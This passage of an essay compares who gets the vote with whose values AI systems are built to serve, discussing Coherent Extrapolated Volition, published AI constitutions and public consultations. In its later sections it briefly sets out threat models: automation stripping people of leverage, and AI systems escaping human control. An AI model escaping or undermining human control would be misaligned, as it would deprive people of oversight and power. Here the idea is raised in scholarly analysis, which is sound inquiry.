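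### Why the absent often do better

Under most theories of democracy, resident foreigners have a stronger claim to vote than citizens abroad because they are subject to the laws that parliament passes. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra argued in 2005 that permanent emigrants should lose the vote because they are no longer subject to those laws. Rainer Bauböck has replied that the vote should depend on a lasting stake in a country's future, which many emigrants keep through family, property and the right to return. A foreigner who has been settled for twenty years also has such a stake, and Bauböck would give them the vote through easier naturalisation, as the German judges suggested. Taxation does not settle who should vote, since the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live but most countries do not.

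Emigrants have been easier to enfranchise than resident foreigners, partly because they already belong to "the people" that constitutions name. A parliament can usually admit them by ordinary law, whereas voters or judges have often made the final decision on foreigners. Emigrants also have relatives at home who vote. Admitting them takes little influence from existing voters, because most emigrants never register and reserved seats can limit the weight of those who do. In 2006 Italy had one deputy for about every 225,000 registered citizens abroad and one for about every 76,000 at home. By 2022, after a cut in the size of parliament, the figures were about 590,000 and 117,000.

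Foreign residents live in the districts where they would vote, sometimes in large numbers. Citizens have mostly let them vote only for local councils, where less is at stake, or given the vote only to a few nationalities under treaty. Britain's Elections Act 2022, which gave emigrants the vote for life, also ended the automatic right of newly arrived European Union citizens to vote in local elections. They can now vote in them only if their home country has an agreement with Britain.

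In June 2025 Italy held a referendum on cutting the residence required for citizenship from ten years to five, which would have opened the national vote to many long-settled immigrants. About 65% of voters said yes, but turnout was only about 30%, below the half the law requires. The more than five million Italian citizens registered abroad counted towards that threshold, although turnout inside Italy was also too low for the proposal to pass.

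## Who is counted when an AI system is given values

Arguments over whether foreign residents and emigrants should vote are about who belongs to the people named in a constitution. No such text names the people whose values an AI system should serve. Companies train systems such as ChatGPT and Claude to prefer some answers to others. When someone asks for a joke about religion or a campaign leaflet, the reply depends partly on whose idea of a good answer the company used. A system's value target is the people and interests its developers build it to serve. Choosing a value target resembles deciding who can vote, because in both cases a few people who already have control decide whose wishes will count.

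### A proposal to count everyone

The best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), is much older than these systems. It argued that if programmers build an AI far more capable than people, which might shape everyone's future, they should give it the goal of acting on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". For example, if Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, a helper who knows the diamond is in box B would give him box B. The AI would estimate what everyone would want in this sense and act where those wishes agreed. Agreement would depend on more than numbers, since a strong and settled wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%.

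Yudkowsky thought an AI's programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting goals. If al-Qaeda's programmers were about to build such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, an American could not persuade them to count only Americans, nor could they persuade him to count only Muslims, but both sides could accept advice to count everyone.

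This argument works best between groups that are unsure which of them will build the system. A group confident of building it first gives up more by agreeing, and Yudkowsky admitted he did not know whether even cautious projects would find nothing to fight over. A reader's comment on *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, raises a harder objection. If the aim is to prevent a fight, the natural method is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal weights would take influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, who are best placed to obstruct the project. White South Africans won guarantees out of proportion to their numbers in 1993 for much the same reason. The wish for peace therefore favours unequal shares, and equal shares need a separate argument based on fairness.

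Leverage also affects whom the proposal counts. Arbital's entry includes small children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI, because ignoring powerless living people would be unfair and because their relatives might object. It leaves out animals and the dead, partly because they cannot protest or withdraw support. Living people could still choose to protect them, and Yudkowsky would let humanity's corrected wishes settle whether to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees".

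Counting everyone does not protect minorities. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish at heart, their corrected wishes might disfranchise the other 20%. He refused to add a bill of rights because the programmers who wrote it would be imposing their own morality on everyone. He would let someone switch the system off but not steer it. Arbital's entry goes further and suggests giving the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote on the result, weighted by how much they contributed. This revives an old defence of property tests, which compared the state to a company where only shareholders voted.

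The rule for settling disagreements matters too. Suppose people bargain over what the AI should do, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person decides alone. Suppose 1% of people want to make life hell for everyone else. If a good future is worth 1 to each of the others and hell is worth −100, the draw has an expected value to them of 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The 1% could therefore demand all the resources in return for doing no harm. Thomas Cederborg pointed this out, and in 2023 Yudkowsky accepted it as reason enough not to start the bargaining from a random draw.

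### Who decides in 2026

The companies that make today's AI systems choose the systems' values themselves. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the character it wants its AI system Claude to have, and it uses the document in training. *Claude's Constitution* lists Anthropic staff and "several Claude models" among its contributors and acknowledges outside reviewers. Anthropic names three "principals" that Claude should help: the company itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. Claude should also weigh other people's interests, but it does not take instructions from them.

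OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published a similar document, the Model Spec, since 2024. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Both companies have consulted the public.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, as they describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). It overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. An experimental model trained on it showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's version, and was about as capable. Anthropic later added one principle from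 the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for its commercial models.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, reviewed 5 to 20 prompts each and ranked four possible answers to every prompt. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers by following the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time and disagreed most over political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

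The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public consent than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its model read the Spec, which may have raised the agreement rate. An average can also hide a group that often disagrees. The average would be 80% if 5% of participants agreed with the Spec half the time and everyone else agreed about 82% of the time. All participants had to read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts.

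After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes the results suggested, postponed some and rejected others. The reviewers considered risks that rankings of single answers cannot show, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. OpenAI says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of priority. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

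Governments have also intervened through regulation and purchasing. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

### Predictions from the history of the franchise

Each explanation of how the vote spread suggests a prediction about AI value targets. These are all inferences, and nobody has tested them.

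| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Developers first accommodate the states, businesses and users that can cost them money or permission to operate | A developer gives up revenue to serve people who can neither pay nor punish it |
| Party advantage | Rival developers court groups they want as customers | The rivals all ignore a large group that would pay |
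| War bargain | People whose writing or work developers need for training win a say while the need lasts | They keep that say after developers stop needing them |
| Diffusion | Developers copy each other's published rules and consultations | Each keeps its own practice for years |
| Persuasion | Groups without leverage gain when including them costs little | Developers refuse them even when it would cost nothing |

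In August 2025, the month it published its survey, OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, and many users who liked its manner complained. Within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. This fits the prediction about leverage, because subscribers could cancel, while the survey's participants could only give opinions.

Customers can also leave for a rival, whereas an English labourer in 1839 would have had to emigrate. The American frontier states are a closer precedent. They offered immigrants the vote to attract them and withdrew it when immigrants kept coming anyway. A developer may likewise stop courting a group of customers once they have no better alternative.

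Non-binding public consultation resembles petitioning. The Chartists' petitions failed because the signers could not withhold anything the Commons needed. Unlike the Commons, AI developers ask for the public's views, and they have published the results, but they choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. If the comparison holds, consultations will change details but rarely the rules that protect developers' revenue or satisfy a government.

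Small children, people who never use AI, future generations and animals cannot bargain at all, so they would depend on advocates. The disability principle, which came from a sample of the general public, shows that this can work, but advocates can also misjudge what the people they speak for want. Poor countries may also have less leverage. Boix warns in *AI and democracy* that automation could bring factories back to rich countries and weaken the economic conditions that help democracy survive elsewhere.

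### If AI removes leverage

Most writing about AI and democracy concerns deepfakes, bots and other ways of manipulating information. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that this focus overlooks a change in the balance of power. The argument starts from theories used to explain the spread of the vote.

In *Is Democracy a Fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) builds on Acemoglu and Robinson to argue that industrial elites had less to fear from voters than landowners did, because an estate is easier to divide than a factory. Industrial elites also had more to fear from strikes, crowds and conscripts. Full automation would reverse both changes. Strikes and refusal to serve in the army would stop mattering, and machines might suppress protests better than police do. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, because most people might live on state payments and demand larger ones.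 On this view, democracy flourished in a "valley" between industrialisation and automation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because of elections and partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need may matter more than elections, though it is less visible. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and soldiers can overthrow, or let others overthrow, a government that does too much harm to the people they come from. If AI did most of the work, elections might continue while governments had less and less reason to respond to voters. The paper compares this with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. States that kept relying on people for this work might fall behind rivals that used AI.

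In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine make a similar comparison going back to the Bronze Age. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm large numbers of ordinary men, which spread power more widely. This is consistent with Onorato and colleagues' finding that mass armies depended on railways. In both accounts, ordinary people's bargaining power depended on a technology and could disappear with it.

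The imaginary country used earlier to discuss 1832 and South Africa shows what losing leverage might do. A rich person's lifetime income there is worth 160 without democracy, 136 with democracy, and 148 with democracy and a guarantee of low taxes.

1. If strikes and unrest cost the rich 20% of their income for as long as they refuse the vote, refusing is worth 128, and they concede.
2. If machines reduce that cost to 10%, refusing is worth 144. The rich reject full democracy but accept it with the guarantee.
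3. If the cost falls to 5%, refusing is worth 152, and they accept neither.

If this is right, people who expect to lose leverage should seek binding rights over AI systems soon, while they can still get them on modest terms.

### Replies to the argument

This argument depends on why the vote was extended in the past. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews theories of why elites shared power and asks whether each would still apply after automation. Von Knebel concludes that automation of work and rising inequality threaten democracy most, but doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason democracy spread, and gives more weight to the need for soldiers and skilled workers. If party competition or persuasion mattered more, automation would remove less of what sustains the vote. Sixteen-year-olds had almost no leverage when they gained the vote in several countries. But they gained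 it mostly because existing voters had little to lose, whereas Garfinkel argues that the rich would have a great deal to lose.

Today's adults also already have the vote, and taking it away is harder than refusing to grant it. Norway found oil more than fifty years after it adopted universal suffrage, and it is still a democracy. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. In *The intelligence curse*, an online discussion of Drago and Laine's essays, one reader likewise rejected the standard account of the resource curse. These cases are only partly reassuring, because Norway still needed its workers, and full automation would remove that need.

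Other critics question the sequence of events. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence, though voters who still had power might interrupt it. Another reader of Drago and Laine thinks that systems able to run the whole economy would escape human control first, which would make bargaining between people a minor problem. Garfinkel's essay gives a roughly four-in-five chance that far fewer people will live under democracy in a thousand years. A commenter thought this forecast too confident without better evidence on how long social trends last.

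Drago and Laine also argue that power would still matter amid abundance, because neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural stopping point and people without power cannot rely on any arrangement lasting. They want developers to build tools that keep ordinary people economically useful. Von Knebel notes that cheap autonomous weapons might restore the threat of revolt, but many dangerous people would also have them.

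Anthropic's constitution contains a partial remedy. Askell and colleagues observe that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many people to cooperate, so they ask Claude to refuse its help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic gives the order. This would replace the check that is lost if AI can take those people's place, but only if the training works, and it leaves Anthropic to define what is illegitimate.

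### Being counted and casting a vote

Even a value target that included everyone would not give people a vote. Voters decide for themselves when to withdraw their support, and officials must count their ballots even if their reasons are bad. People in a value target depend on someone else's estimate of what they want, and the developer can change the target without asking them. The philosopher James Mill defended a similar dependence in 1820, when he argued that women could be denied the vote because their fathers' and husbands' interests included theirs.

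Yudkowsky expected direct voting to replace the AI's estimates once people had "grown enough to handle it". Some members of India's Constituent Assembly wanted illiterate people to wait ten years for the vote for similar reasons. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, people's wishes would count while they waited, but the AI's estimate of those wishes would also determine when they were ready.
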